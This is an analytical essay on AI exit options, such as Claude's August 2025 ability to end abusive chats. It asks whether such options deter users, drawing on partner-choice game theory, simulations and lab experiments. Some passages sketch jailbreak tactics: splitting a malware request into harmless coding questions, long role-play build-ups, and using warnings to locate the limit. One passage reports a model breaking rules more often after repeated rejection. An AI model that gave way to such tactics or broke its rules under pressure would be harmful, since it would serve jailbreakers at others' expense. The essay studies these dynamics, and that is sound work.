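# Whether an exit option changes how adversarial users treat AI systems

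## What a model's exit option is and how it might change users' behaviour

An exit option is an AI model's ability to end or suspend an interaction with a user. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ordinarily lack this ability and reply to every message, even if a user insults them for an hour. In August 2025, the American company Anthropic let two versions of Claude end such conversations.

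No published study appears to have measured how an exit option changes users' behaviour. Users might hold back, find a way round it, take their insults to another chatbot, treat getting a chat closed as an achievement, or open a new chat. Research on exit options has so far looked at the models' behaviour. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested how often models leave when researchers offer them a way out. *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) compared how a model speaks under pressure with and without an exit tool.

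The idea came from people concerned with the welfare of the models. Robert Long proposed it in *Preliminary Review of AI Welfare Interventions*, a March 2025 working paper for Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have interests of their own. Long warned that users may learn to avoid triggering the exit without reducing the conduct that would otherwise have triggered it, and Ensign and colleagues repeat this warning in their list of risks. Eleos AI also asks, in *Research priorities for AI welfare*, whether such measures could provoke a backlash or harm relations between people and AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised exit rights at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to the review of the year *Digital minds in 2025*. The company then announced its exit feature on 15 August 2025, in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare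 subset of conversations*. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) call this the first product decision that a company has made because language models might have welfare.

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about Claude's moral status. Erik Hoel argues against giving Claude an exit option in *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*. In *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights*, Long also doubts that Claude is conscious but tentatively supports a limited exit as a precaution with little downside. Goldstein and Lederman object that, if Claude does have interests, ending a conversation could be akin to unintended suicide.

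### Claude's exit of August 2025

In tests before release, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it was able to. It did so mostly when users persisted with abuse or harmful requests after it had refused several times and tried to redirect them. Similarly, the public feature lets Claude end a conversation only as a last resort, when several attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user explicitly asks it to. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

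The exit is a tool, meaning a command that the model can issue to the surrounding software. According to Ensign and colleagues' summary of the instructions that came with it, Claude must explicitly warn the user before using it, a requirement that Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention. So a user who has cursed at Claude for twenty messages should already have received refusals, attempts to change the subject, and a warning.

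After that the thread accepts no more messages. The user sees a notice that Claude has ended the chat, and a bar at the bottom reads "Chat ended by Claude", beside buttons for starting a new chat and sending feedback. The user's other conversations are unaffected, and a new one can begin at once. The user can also edit an earlier message in the closed thread and continue from there in a new branch, which Anthropic allowed so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations* called it "somewhat trivial" to continue after an exit, and thought Anthropic had intended it to be.

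### How an exit differs from a refusal, a filter or a ban

Several other things can stop a user from getting an answer. They differ in who acts and in how much they shut.

| Measure | Who acts | What stops | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model | One answer | Ask again in the same thread |
| Output filter | Separate software | The text it blocks | Usually, ask again in the same thread |
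| Exit option | The model | The interaction, for a time or for good | With Claude, start a new chat or edit an old message |
| Account ban | The provider | All use of the account | Appeal, open another account, go elsewhere |
| The user's own leaving | The user | The conversation | Come back at will |

Refusal and exit are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Ensign and colleagues count any failure to do what the user wants as a refusal, including a quiet change of subject, and count only the use of the exit option as an exit. They had open models continue real conversations from two public collections of chat logs. The models exited without refusing in 0 to 13% of conversations, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the exit.

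Exit options are harder to distinguish from filters. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could end a conversation because an automated classifier had been triggered, or because the model followed its written instructions to stop when a confrontation arose. Only the second fits the definition of an exit option used here, but users would have found it hard to tell which had ended their chat.

Many hostile conversations end because the user gets bored and leaves. Unless the provider logs who ended each one, a researcher could credit the exit option with stopping conversations that would have ended anyway.

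### The design choices that matter for users

Claude's feature is one design among many, and a finding about it need not carry over to a different one.

How well a user can predict an exit depends partly on who decides to trigger it. When the model decides, the threshold varies from model to model. In experiments by Ensign and colleagues on real conversations, models left between 0.28 and 32% of the time, depending on the model and on how they were offered the choice. The researchers estimated that the true range was closer to 0.06 to 7%, because some models had mistaken the question for part of the user's task and because continuing another model's transcript inflated the rates. Models also left when a user accurately corrected them, wrote in capitals or raised a "gross" subject. Exits in such cases will annoy users who were never adversarial, and any study of an exit option's effects has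 to separate these users from adversarial ones.

Exit options differ in what they close and for how long. Claude's exit permanently closes one thread, but the user can start a new chat. How much a user loses depends on the *restart cost*: the time, money or lost work needed to resume with the same model after an exit. For Claude in August 2025, this was a click or two, plus any context the edit function could not recover. A provider could raise it by suspending the whole account for an hour, or by locking the device, which would also stop someone from switching to a second account. Auren, a subscription companion app that runs on Claude, already has timeouts that cover all of a user's chats and can lengthen into a permanent block. Ensign and colleagues suggest a milder variant that would leave the thread open and let the model decline to answer until the user calms down or changes the subject.

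An exit option can deter only users who know about it. Anthropic published the rules for the feature but expected that the vast majority of users would never notice it in normal use, so most people who reach the exit may first learn of it from the warning. The warning gives them a chance to stop, but it also shows them roughly where the limit is, which helps anyone who wants to stay just short of it.

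Finally, a provider has to decide who appears to have ended the chat. "Chat ended by Claude" presents the closure as the model's choice, but the same software could have displayed a neutral message about a technical limit or a breach of company policy. The wording may not matter to someone trying to extract a recipe for a toxin, while someone trying to provoke Claude may read "ended by Claude" as proof of success.

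### Abusive users and jailbreakers

Anthropic's announcement uses the phrase "persistently harmful or abusive" for interactions with users who have different aims. An *abusive user* insults, threatens or torments a model, usually for the act itself or for the reaction. A *jailbreaker* tries to get output that the model is trained to withhold, such as working malware, and may be polite throughout. The two can still look similar from the model's side. The Center for AI Safety scores common kinds of interaction on an index of AI wellbeing, where zero is neutral. Violent threats score −1.33 and attempted jailbreaks score −1.63, the lowest on its list. There would be reason for an exit designed around the model's welfare to apply to both.

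Ending a conversation affects abusive users and jailbreakers differently. A refusal takes nothing from a user who only sent an insult, because the insult didn't request anything. Ending the conversation stops that user from insulting the model, at least until they open a new chat. A refusal already sets a jailbreaker back, and a conversation full of refusals may be hardly worth keeping. Losing it matters to them mainly when the attempt depends on a long build-up, such as a role-play or a series of harmless steps, that they would have to repeat.

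An exit could matter more to jailbreakers than a refusal does when their jailbreak suppresses refusals but not exits. Ensign and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The jailbreaks generally lowered the rate of refusal but tended to raise the rate of exit. With some of them, the models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0 to 2% without a jailbreak. An exit might therefore stop some attempts that get past refusal, but the evidence is thin. The 34% is an approximation, calculated for some methods by multiplying separate rates of non-refusal and exit, and the researchers had told the models that choosing to leave would not end anything. The test prompts also included no abusive users, so the study can't compare them with jailbreakers.

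Real people will not always sort themselves so neatly. A jailbreaker on the tenth failed attempt may well start swearing.

### What users might do

*Deterrence* is a fall in attempts because people expect to lose something by trying. Someone who has spent weeks writing a novel with Claude in a single thread, and has read about the exit, might hold back an insult rather than risk losing the thread. (The edit function would save much of the work, but the writer may not know that.) Claude doesn't have to end the conversation for this to happen, as long as the expected loss outweighs the satisfaction of the insult. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion hoped for something similar, reasoning that if people pick up social habits from chatbots, it is probably better that bad ones have consequences. The same commenter guessed that users could easily get round the feature.

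A user makes a *change of tactics* when they keep the same aim on the same system but act so as not to trigger the exit. A jailbreaker who wants malware might split the request into a dozen ordinary coding questions. An abusive user who has seen the warning might apologise, wait three messages and begin again more mildly. Long's review warned of this outcome, which is hard to detect because the number of exits falls and the feature appears to be working.

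In *displacement*, the user takes the same conduct to another system. A user whose conversation Claude has ended might download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on a home computer, and abuse that instead. Moving to another conversation with Claude does not count as displacement. Displaced and deterred users look the same in Anthropic's records because both have stopped abusing Claude, so telling them apart would require evidence from outside the company.

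An exit can also attract or intensify the behaviour it is supposed to end, because users may treat it as a reward, a challenge or an insult. This effect is called *provocation*. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports a mild case from the launch, in which its reporter tried to make Claude end a conversation and Claude kept chatting. A journalist testing a new product is hardly an abuser, but without the feature the reporter would have had nothing to test, and other curious users may try less innocent methods.

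Or there may be *no effect*. The user reads the notice, presses the button for a new chat and pastes in the same message.

A population of users can show all of these effects at once. If an exit deters a hundred people and provokes a hundred others, the total amount of adversarial behaviour barely changes, and researchers who measured only that total would conclude that the exit had no effect.

### Truncation

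Even a real fall in recorded abuse may not reflect any change in users. *Truncation* is a fall that occurs only because conversations end early. Suppose a hundred users each open one thread and send ten insults, so the log holds 1,000 insulting messages. The provider then introduces an exit that closes a thread after the third insult. If no one opens another thread, the log holds 300, a drop of 70%, even though all hundred users began exactly as before and stopped only because their threads closed.

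If half of the users open a second chat and send three more insults before that one closes too, the log holds 450 messages, 55% fewer than at the start, and 150 abusive conversations, 50% more. The number of abusive users has not changed. A researcher could therefore report the same behaviour as a large improvement, a marked deterioration or no difference, depending on whether they count messages, conversations or people.

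The *re-offence ratio*, the share of conversations with a further offence after the system's first response to one, has a similar problem. If that first response is an exit, the ratio is zero by construction, because a closed conversation cannot contain a second offence. Ensign and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They reported the share of conversations with an exit rather than the share of messages, because a working exit would have ended each conversation at the first message that triggered it. To study deterrence, a researcher has to follow users into their next conversations or count how many people offend in the first place.

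Ending hostile conversations early could still help a provider, even if no user behaves better as a result. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) tested the open model Gemma-3-27B-Instruct with simulated users who repeatedly rejected its answers, in one setting with the words "Still wrong. Think harder." After seven rejections, the model was substantially more likely to break rules. Rejection is not the same as abuse, and Claude may not react as Gemma did. But if long hostile conversations do make models less reliable, an exit option would reduce that risk by cutting them short.

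## What the theory of partner choice predicts

Partner choice means selecting whom to interact with and leaving those who treat one badly. Biologists and economists use it to explain why unrelated animals, traders and employees often treat each other well even when cheating would benefit them more in the short run. Claude's exit option is a limited form of partner choice, because Claude can leave a user but cannot choose the next one. The theory predicts that the ability to leave improves a partner's behaviour, but only if that partner loses something when the other leaves. A chatbot's user can often start again with almost no effort, so whether the theory predicts better behaviour from users depends largely on what else they could lose.

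### Competing for a partner

Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, explain partner choice with two imaginary animals. A snake guards a nest in the desert, and some of her eggs overheat unless a "shadowbird" nests with her and shades them with its tail. A long tail gives more shade but takes more of the bird's resources to grow. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. If only one bird applies, the snake does best to accept it even if its tail is short, so the bird does best with a short tail, which gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

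Now suppose two birds apply and the snake takes the one with the longer tail. If both had short tails, each would have an even chance of the place and an expected payoff of 2, but either could secure the place by growing a long tail and get 3. Both therefore grow long tails, and each has an expected payoff of 0. The snake can reject a bird whether one bird applies or two, but this changes the birds' behaviour only when another bird is waiting.

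Chatbot users are in a position much like the snake's. Several companies offer similar products and compete for them, while a chatbot that turns one user away does not gain a better one by doing so. On this reasoning, market pressure pushes chatbots to tolerate more from users, and a company whose model never ends a conversation might gain some of the users a stricter model has cut off.

The economist Albert Hirschman drew a related distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers who find that a product has got worse can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice), and loyalty inclines them towards voice. A chatbot's refusals, redirections and warnings are a kind of voice, and Anthropic's rule that Claude should leave only as a last resort puts voice before exit. But a customer's exit puts pressure on a firm by reducing its revenue. When Claude ends a chat, the user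 loses that thread, and Anthropic bears any loss of revenue.

The option to switch partners can also help cheats. Noë and Hammerstein point out that it lets an animal punish a cheat by replacing it, but it also lets a cheat move on to a new partner before the old one can retaliate. Game theorists have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma to study which effect is larger.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a way out

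In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player always gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, yet if both defect, they each get 1 point instead of the 3 they would have gotten by cooperating.

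Repetition can solve the problem because, if the same two people play many times, either can answer defection with defection, and the prospect of losing future cooperation makes it sensible to cooperate now. The option to leave also changes the players' incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a one-round version, called the optional prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can also decline to play, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Someone who expects the other to defect then does best to opt out, so mutual defection is no longer a stable outcome.

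A conversation with a chatbot fits this game loosely. The user cooperates by being civil or by asking only for what the model is allowed to give, and the model cooperates by helping. A user who torments the model while still getting help, or who tricks it into writing malware, gets the defector's payoff.

The ability to leave and find a new partner makes cooperation harder to start. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled a large society in which people are paired at random, either partner can leave after any round, and new partners know nothing about each other's past. An early version, *Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2006), gives the examples of borrowers who default and move to another city, and workers who shirk and then quit. It also proves that a society in which everyone cooperates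 at the first meeting cannot be stable, because a newcomer could defect against each new partner and leave at once, earning the game's highest payoff every round. Neither retaliation nor a bad reputation would deter the newcomer, who leaves before the partner can respond and whose next partner doesn't know about the defection.

Cooperation can survive if people start every partnership with a period of mutual defection, which theorists call *trust-building*. The examples in *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) use a game in which a player can give up 1 to give the other 3. Each player therefore gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. After each round, a fifth of the pairs break up by chance.

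If everyone cooperates from the first meeting, the average player earns 2 a round, and a cheat who defects on each partner and then leaves earns 3. If everyone instead defects in the first round with a new partner and cooperates from then on, the average player's earnings fall to 1.6, because a fifth of all rounds are now first rounds, in which nobody earns anything. The cheat has to go through one of these rounds with every new partner before exploiting them, and averages only 1.33, so cheating now earns less than cooperating.

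Claude starts each new chat ready to help. In this model's terms, it cooperates at the first meeting, and cheats can exploit that policy. In theory, the remedy would be to give every new user poor service for a while, but few companies would want to sell a chatbot that did this. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* examines a gentler remedy, in which partners who have reached the cooperative stage can give each other a letter to show to the next partner. These letters shorten trust-building even though nobody can verify their contents. The chatbot equivalent might be a note on the user's account that earlier conversations went well.

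### Simulated populations

These proofs show which societies could be stable, but not whether a population would ever become one. Simulations address that question, and the results of most of those relevant to exit options favour leaving.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, tested the option to leave, which they call *conditional dissociation*, on its own. They simulated 400 individuals playing the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 given above. Each individual followed one of eight fixed strategies, which determined whether it always cooperated or always defected, whether it stayed with a partner who had cooperated, and whether it stayed with one who had defected. Individuals could not retaliate, remember former partners or check reputations. When individuals died, their replacements mostly copied the strategies that were earning the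 most.

The level of cooperation depended on how long individuals lived. Cooperation nearly disappeared when expected lifetimes were under about 8 rounds and settled at a substantial level when they were over about 30. At 20 rounds, the population sometimes switched between these two outcomes. When lifetimes were long and the population began with cooperators who never left a partner, defectors typically multiplied by exploiting them until few of those cooperators were left. Cooperators who left defectors then took over, because they spent most of their lives paired with one another.

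Defectors persisted in these populations. Even in cooperative periods, one of the most common strategies was to defect, stay with any partner who tolerated it and leave other defectors. But defectors whose partners left went back to a pool of single players that contained many other defectors, so their next match was likely to be bad. Starting over therefore put them at a disadvantage, even without a period of trust-building with each new partner. An abusive user who leaves Claude doesn't enter such a pool. The next chatbot, or the next chat with Claude, will probably be about as patient as the last.

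Graser and colleagues allowed far more complicated strategies, including retaliation, and simulated populations of 100 with and without the option to leave. Averaged over the benefits and break-up rates they tried, cooperation was 42% higher with the option. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, because it depends on where they stopped the range, but cooperation was at least as high with the option in every combination they tried.

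They also compared two ways of punishing a defector. After one round of trust-building, some players responded to a defection by defecting forever, and others by leaving. When defectors are rare, the players who stay hurt them more. A defector exploits such a partner for one round and then gets nothing until chance separates them, whereas a player who leaves frees the defector to exploit someone else. With the numbers used above, a lone defector averages 0.48 a round among players who stay and 1.33 among players who leave. As defectors become more common, the advantage shifts to leaving, because the abandoned defectors increasingly meet each other. Wherever cooperation eventually prevailed, the players who left did better than those who stayed to punish.

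Abusive users are presumably a small minority of a chatbot's users, so the result for rare defectors may be more relevant. A chatbot that stays in the conversation and answers every insult with the same dull refusal resembles the player who stays and punishes, because it occupies the user without rewarding them. Ending the conversation may lead the user to look for a more responsive target. This assumes that refusals are unrewarding, but some users may enjoy them.

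The option to leave can support cooperation even when players make mistakes. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd (2025), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave*, let players make errors and choose among all 162 strategies that depend only on the last round. When outside events seldom broke up pairs, cooperation was significantly higher and more robust with the option to leave. At moderate rates of error and experimentation, the classic strategies that never leave, such as repeating the partner's last move, almost died out.

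Even so, these simulations are weak evidence about deterrence. Defectors in the 2014 model never switch to cooperating. Cooperation spreads because defectors earn less and newcomers stop copying them, and a population of chatbot users is not replaced in that way. Economists have also simulated players who learn from experience. In those simulations, choosing partners well can slowly convert defectors, but only because cooperators visibly earn more. In a laboratory game that Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2016) report in *Reciprocity Evolving*, partner choice also raised human players' contributions by 13.9 percentage points over random matching.

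### Why starting again has to cost something

Labour economics has the simplest explanation of what makes losing a relationship a penalty. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models workers who would rather not make an effort and employers who catch only some of the shirkers. If there are jobs for everyone at the same wage, a worker fired for shirking can start an identical job at once. Workers then lose nothing by being fired, so they all shirk.

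A worker will make the effort only if the chance of getting caught shirking, multiplied by the loss that follows, is at least as great as the effort saved. One firm can create such a loss by paying more than the others. When every firm does this, no job is better than another, but firms also hire fewer people at the higher wage, so workers keep working to avoid unemployment. In the model, the wage needed to prevent shirking rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero. Unemployment benefits also raise that wage, because they reduce the loss from being fired.

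Chatbot users face nothing like unemployment, because a company can serve one more user without dismissing another and has good reason to do so. If Claude were much better than its rivals, losing access to it would hurt a user in the way that losing an unusually well-paid job hurts a worker. But closing one thread does not take away access to Claude, and even a full ban would matter less as rival models catch up. Open-weight models are similar to unemployment benefits in that they guarantee users an alternative.

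Someone can also avoid the loss by returning under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities where anyone can shed a bad reputation this way. They describe a woman who won sympathy from an eating disorder support group by inventing troubles. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she moved to another.

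In one model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and everyone can look up what each name has done before. If names are permanent, players can defect against anyone who misbehaved in the last round, and cooperation is nearly complete. If players can change names freely, this punishment fails because offenders can return under new names. Cooperation can still survive if established players sometimes defect against newcomers and the newcomers tolerate it. A new name is then worth less than an old one with a good record, so established players have a reason to protect theirs.

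Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population, where somebody misbehaves in almost every round through malice or by mistake, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than distrusting newcomers from the start. It would be kinder to distrust them only after somebody misbehaves, but in such a population that would mean distrusting them almost all the time. The total loss is modest. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the best possible result is about 95% of full cooperation. But newcomers bear most of that loss, even though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong.

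An entry fee could replace the dues, but a single fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep poor players out. In one example, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once and returning under a new name gains a player 1 point, so the fee would have to exceed 100 to deter a wealthy cheat. A poor player can expect about 10 points from a lifetime in the game, so would never join at that price. A paid chatbot subscription might likewise keep out some people with little money while hardly deterring a well-funded jailbreaker.

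Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community. An intermediary checks that the person has not had one before, then certifies it with a cryptographic signature without learning which identifier belongs to whom. Members stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new identifier. Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly argue that online accountability usually fails because people can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous.

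After Claude ends a chat, the user can start afresh without even taking a new name. Anthropic could link the old and new chats, since it can see that they come from the same account. This would make it harder to start afresh with Claude, but it would not affect other companies' models unless the companies shared identifiers, and no such scheme could cover a model that people run on their own computers.

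### Where a chatbot differs from a partner

Partner-choice models assume that a partner's time is limited. A person who leaves you for somebody else is no longer available, and you may have to compete to get them back. A chatbot serves millions of users at once, so treating it badly doesn't make it leave you for another user. If it ends the conversation, the only consequences for you are the ones the provider has chosen.

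Most of the models also assume that people remember their current partner's conduct for as long as the partnership lasts, and in Friedman and Resnick's model, everyone can look up a name's whole record. A chatbot without memory across conversations can't recognize a returning abuser. Players in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model also know nothing about a new partner's past after a separation, but they are unlikely to be paired with the same cheat again.

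In the theory of partner choice, a threat to leave is credible because the one who leaves expects to do better elsewhere, which is why the snake with a single applicant has to accept a short tail. Claude doesn't get a better user by leaving, and whether it has interests that an exit could serve is uncertain. But Anthropic trained Claude to leave in certain circumstances, so a user can believe the threat without believing that Claude gains anything by carrying it out. The evolutionary result that leavers prosper and multiply doesn't carry over to chatbots, because those with an exit option will spread only if companies choose to build them.

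Users' motives also fit the theory poorly. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma would always rather the partner stayed and cooperated. But someone who torments a chatbot to get a reaction may see its exit as the best reaction available, much as a child may hit a tortoise-shaped robot again to see it retreat into its shell. Friedman and Resnick allow for malicious players who like to see others suffer, but assume that the other players cannot deter them and have to work around them.

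### When an abusive user would stop

Much of this difficulty goes away if the analysis covers only the user's decision and leaves out what the chatbot gains. The model below is illustrative and uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

A user gets satisfaction *g* from abusing a chatbot in one conversation. The abuse triggers an exit with probability *p*, and the exit may itself please the user by an amount *r*. It also costs the user something, which depends on the user's *outside option*, the best thing a person can do once a relationship ends. The user can start again with the same model at restart cost *k*, move to a rival at cost *s*, which includes putting up with a worse product, or give up chatbots altogether and lose their value, *V*. A sensible user takes the cheapest of these, so the loss *L* is the smallest of *k*, *s* and *V*. Abuse pays when

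*g* + *pr* > *pL*.

If the exit gives the user no pleasure, this is Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition for shirking, with the satisfaction of abuse in place of the effort saved. In that case, with *g* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the user stops only if *L* is greater than 2.

| Situation | *k* | *s* | *V* | *r* | *L* | Expected gain from abuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting is almost free | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Abuses, then restarts |
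| Restarting is costly, a rival is close | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Abuses, then moves to the rival |
| Restarting and moving are both costly | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −1 | Does not abuse |
| The same, but the exit is fun | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | Abuses again |
| The user has little use for chatbots | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Abuses, then gives up |

Raising the restart cost from 0.1 to 5, which would be a drastic change for a real product, only moves the abuse elsewhere if a rival is easy to reach. Deterring it would require making every way out difficult at once, and a single provider controls only one of them. The last row is also discouraging, because someone who came only to be cruel, and has no other use for a chatbot, has little to lose. The novelist with a long thread has much more to lose, but is probably not the main source of abuse.

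The probability of an exit matters as much as the loss. If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss needed to deter the same user rises from 2 to 10. This is especially relevant to Claude because its exit is a last resort. A user who stops after two or three insults runs almost no risk of an exit, and one who continues has had most of the satisfaction by the time the thread closes.

Users can also lower *p* themselves by choosing milder abuse. For the deterred user in the third row, *L* is 4. If milder abuse gave this user a satisfaction of 0.6 and triggered an exit only a tenth of the time, the expected gain would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is higher than the gain from either full abuse (−1) or good behaviour (0). In this example, raising the loss far enough to stop full abuse leads the user to switch to milder abuse. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much less harm the milder abuse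 does.

Mistaken exits also impose a heavy loss on ordinary users. If the model wrongly ends one in a hundred ordinary conversations and each exit lowers the user's payoff by 4, the total loss over a thousand such conversations is 40. Newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model similarly bear losses because of other people's misconduct. The provider could reduce mistaken exits by making the model slower to leave, but that would also lower *p* for abusive users.

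### What an exit costs a jailbreaker

A jailbreaker does not enjoy each attempt, so the sum works differently. What matters is how much effort it takes, on average, to get one success. Let each attempt cost *a* in time and effort and succeed with probability *q*. Someone who keeps trying until an attempt works will need 1/*q* attempts on average. If each attempt also triggers an exit with probability *p*, and each exit costs *k*, the expected cost of a success is

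(*a* + *pk*) / *q*.

Suppose that an attempt takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds one time in fifty, so *q* is 0.02. Without an exit option, a success takes 50 units on average. If every attempt ends in an exit but restarting takes only 0.1 units, the average rises to 55, which would deter few people who were willing to spend 50. If restarting takes 5 units, the average rises to 300, and a jailbreaker who thinks the output is worth 200 units would give up on this model.

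But that jailbreaker might switch to another system. If a rival without an exit option is equally easy to break and its output is as useful, a one-off switching effort of 4 brings the total effort there to 54. That is far below 300, and slightly below the 55 required if restarting takes almost no effort.

An exit may do more by making attempts fail. If interrupting long build-ups halves *q* to 0.01, the effort needed for a success more than doubles, from 50 to 110, even if each restart adds only 0.1. For a provider unwilling to lock people out, cutting attempts short therefore looks more promising than making restarts harder. The effect will be small for jailbreakers who can paste a saved script into a new chat or use Claude's edit function.

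The success rate can also rise, because warnings and exits help a jailbreaker find the limit. If *q* rose from 0.02 to 0.025 as a result, a success would take 44 units of effort with the low-effort restart, less than before the model had an exit option.

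## Laboratory games in which people can leave or expel a partner

Being able to leave a partner may make people cooperate less, because they don't depend on that partner for help later, or more, because they can look for a partner they like. Boone and Macy (1999), in *Unlocking the Doors of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested both ideas with "Trump", a card game that works like a prisoner's dilemma. In their first experiment, an exit option made players less dependent on each other but more selective than players who had to stay. Dependence and selectivity both increased cooperation, but in different players, and the overall rate was the same with or without the exit option. In the second experiment, the comparison group had to leave their partners. Compared with that group, players with an exit option were more selective but no less dependent, and cooperation was higher, though only among people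 who played defensively.

Chatbot users have always been able to leave, so they already depend little on any one conversation, and letting the model leave too won't necessarily change that. An exit option also does little to help the model select its partners, because Claude can't choose who writes to it next.

### Who leaves, and what happens to cooperation

Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared two exit rules with a game that had no exit. Students in Barcelona played in groups of seven, each playing separate ten-round games with the other six at the same time. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, and two defectors lost 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 6. In some sessions, players could sit out a round for 0 points, which was better than mutual defection. Under one exit rule,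 a pair played unless both players declined, while the other required both to agree.

| | No exit | Play unless both decline | Play only if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, share of all choices | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| Defection, share of all choices | 64% | 26% | 20% |
| No game | – | 36% | 54% |
| Cooperation, share of choices in games played | 36% | 58% | 51% |

The rule in the last column is closest to Claude's exit, because Claude can end a chat that the user wants to continue. Total cooperation was lower under that rule than with no exit, although with only three groups under each rule, the difference could be due to chance. Cooperation was higher in the games that went ahead, but much of this increase came from bad pairs no longer playing. A researcher who looked only at those games would mistake it for an improvement in people's behaviour. Truncated chat logs pose a similar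 problem. However, players encountered defection far less often, which is the aim of an exit designed for a model's welfare.

The middle rule also shows how people who wanted to leave behaved when they had to stay, because a partner could make them play. They defected 81% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had chosen to play. Players tried to leave after 68% of rounds of mutual defection and only 2% of rounds of mutual cooperation. An exit option is meant to restrain people who exploit cooperators, but after doing so they opted out of the next round about as often (49%) as their victims did (48%).

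Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) distinguish punishing a partner, which aims to change the partner's behaviour, from rejecting them in favour of someone more cooperative. But the possibility of rejection can also change behaviour, so an exit option can raise cooperation in two ways. One is *reform*, in which people who would have defected start to cooperate. The other is *sorting*, in which they go on defecting but cooperators stop playing with them. Hauk and Nagel's results look mostly like sorting. For a chatbot, reform would mean users behave better, while sorting would mean they behave the same way somewhere else.

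It also matters how unpleasant a bad relationship is. *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option* (Hauk, 1999) tested a version in which each player gained 1 point from mutual defection instead of losing 1, which made sitting out worse than mutual defection. Players cooperated much less than in the original game without an exit. Hauk's explanation is that people will risk cooperating to escape a loss but will settle for a small, safe gain. The payoffs and the exit changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either. But it suggests that a user who finds a hostile, unproductive chat mildly entertaining has little reason to improve it.

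### Choosing the next partner

In many of the experiments whose results favour partner choice, people can find a new partner as well as leave the old one. Wang, Suri and Watts, in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, had groups of 24 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players could propose and delete links to one another. Cooperation and average earnings rose significantly. Even infrequent chances to change partners had a large effect, and the additional effect shrank as those chances became more frequent.

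With ordinary payoffs, cooperators mostly avoided linking to defectors but seldom cut the links they already had, and cooperation suffered as a result. When the researchers changed the payoffs, cooperators did cut off defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. This is moderately encouraging for exit options, since Claude can cut users off but can't avoid being linked to them to begin with. However, a defector in a group of 24 can run short of partners after being cut off, which can't happen to a chatbot user.

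The experiment by Strømland and colleagues gives better evidence of reform. They put 128 students into groups of eight for 30 rounds. In each round, players divided 20 items between themselves and a project shared with one partner, and each item given to the project was worth 0.7 to each of them. In some groups, two players who named each other became partners, and the software paired the rest at random. In others, all pairing was random. Players who could choose contributed 12.3 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone had a record to be judged on. They seem to have been trying to make a good impression, although a difference of this size could have arisen by chance (p = 0.06 on a one-sided test).

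Some groups also had a chat room, which raised contributions by 28.2 percentage points over random pairing, about twice the effect of choosing partners. Adding partner choice to the chat room made almost no further difference. If this carries over to chatbots, what Claude tells a user before leaving may matter more than leaving itself. However, the students were talking to equals in front of the whole group, which is quite different from a private warning from a chatbot.

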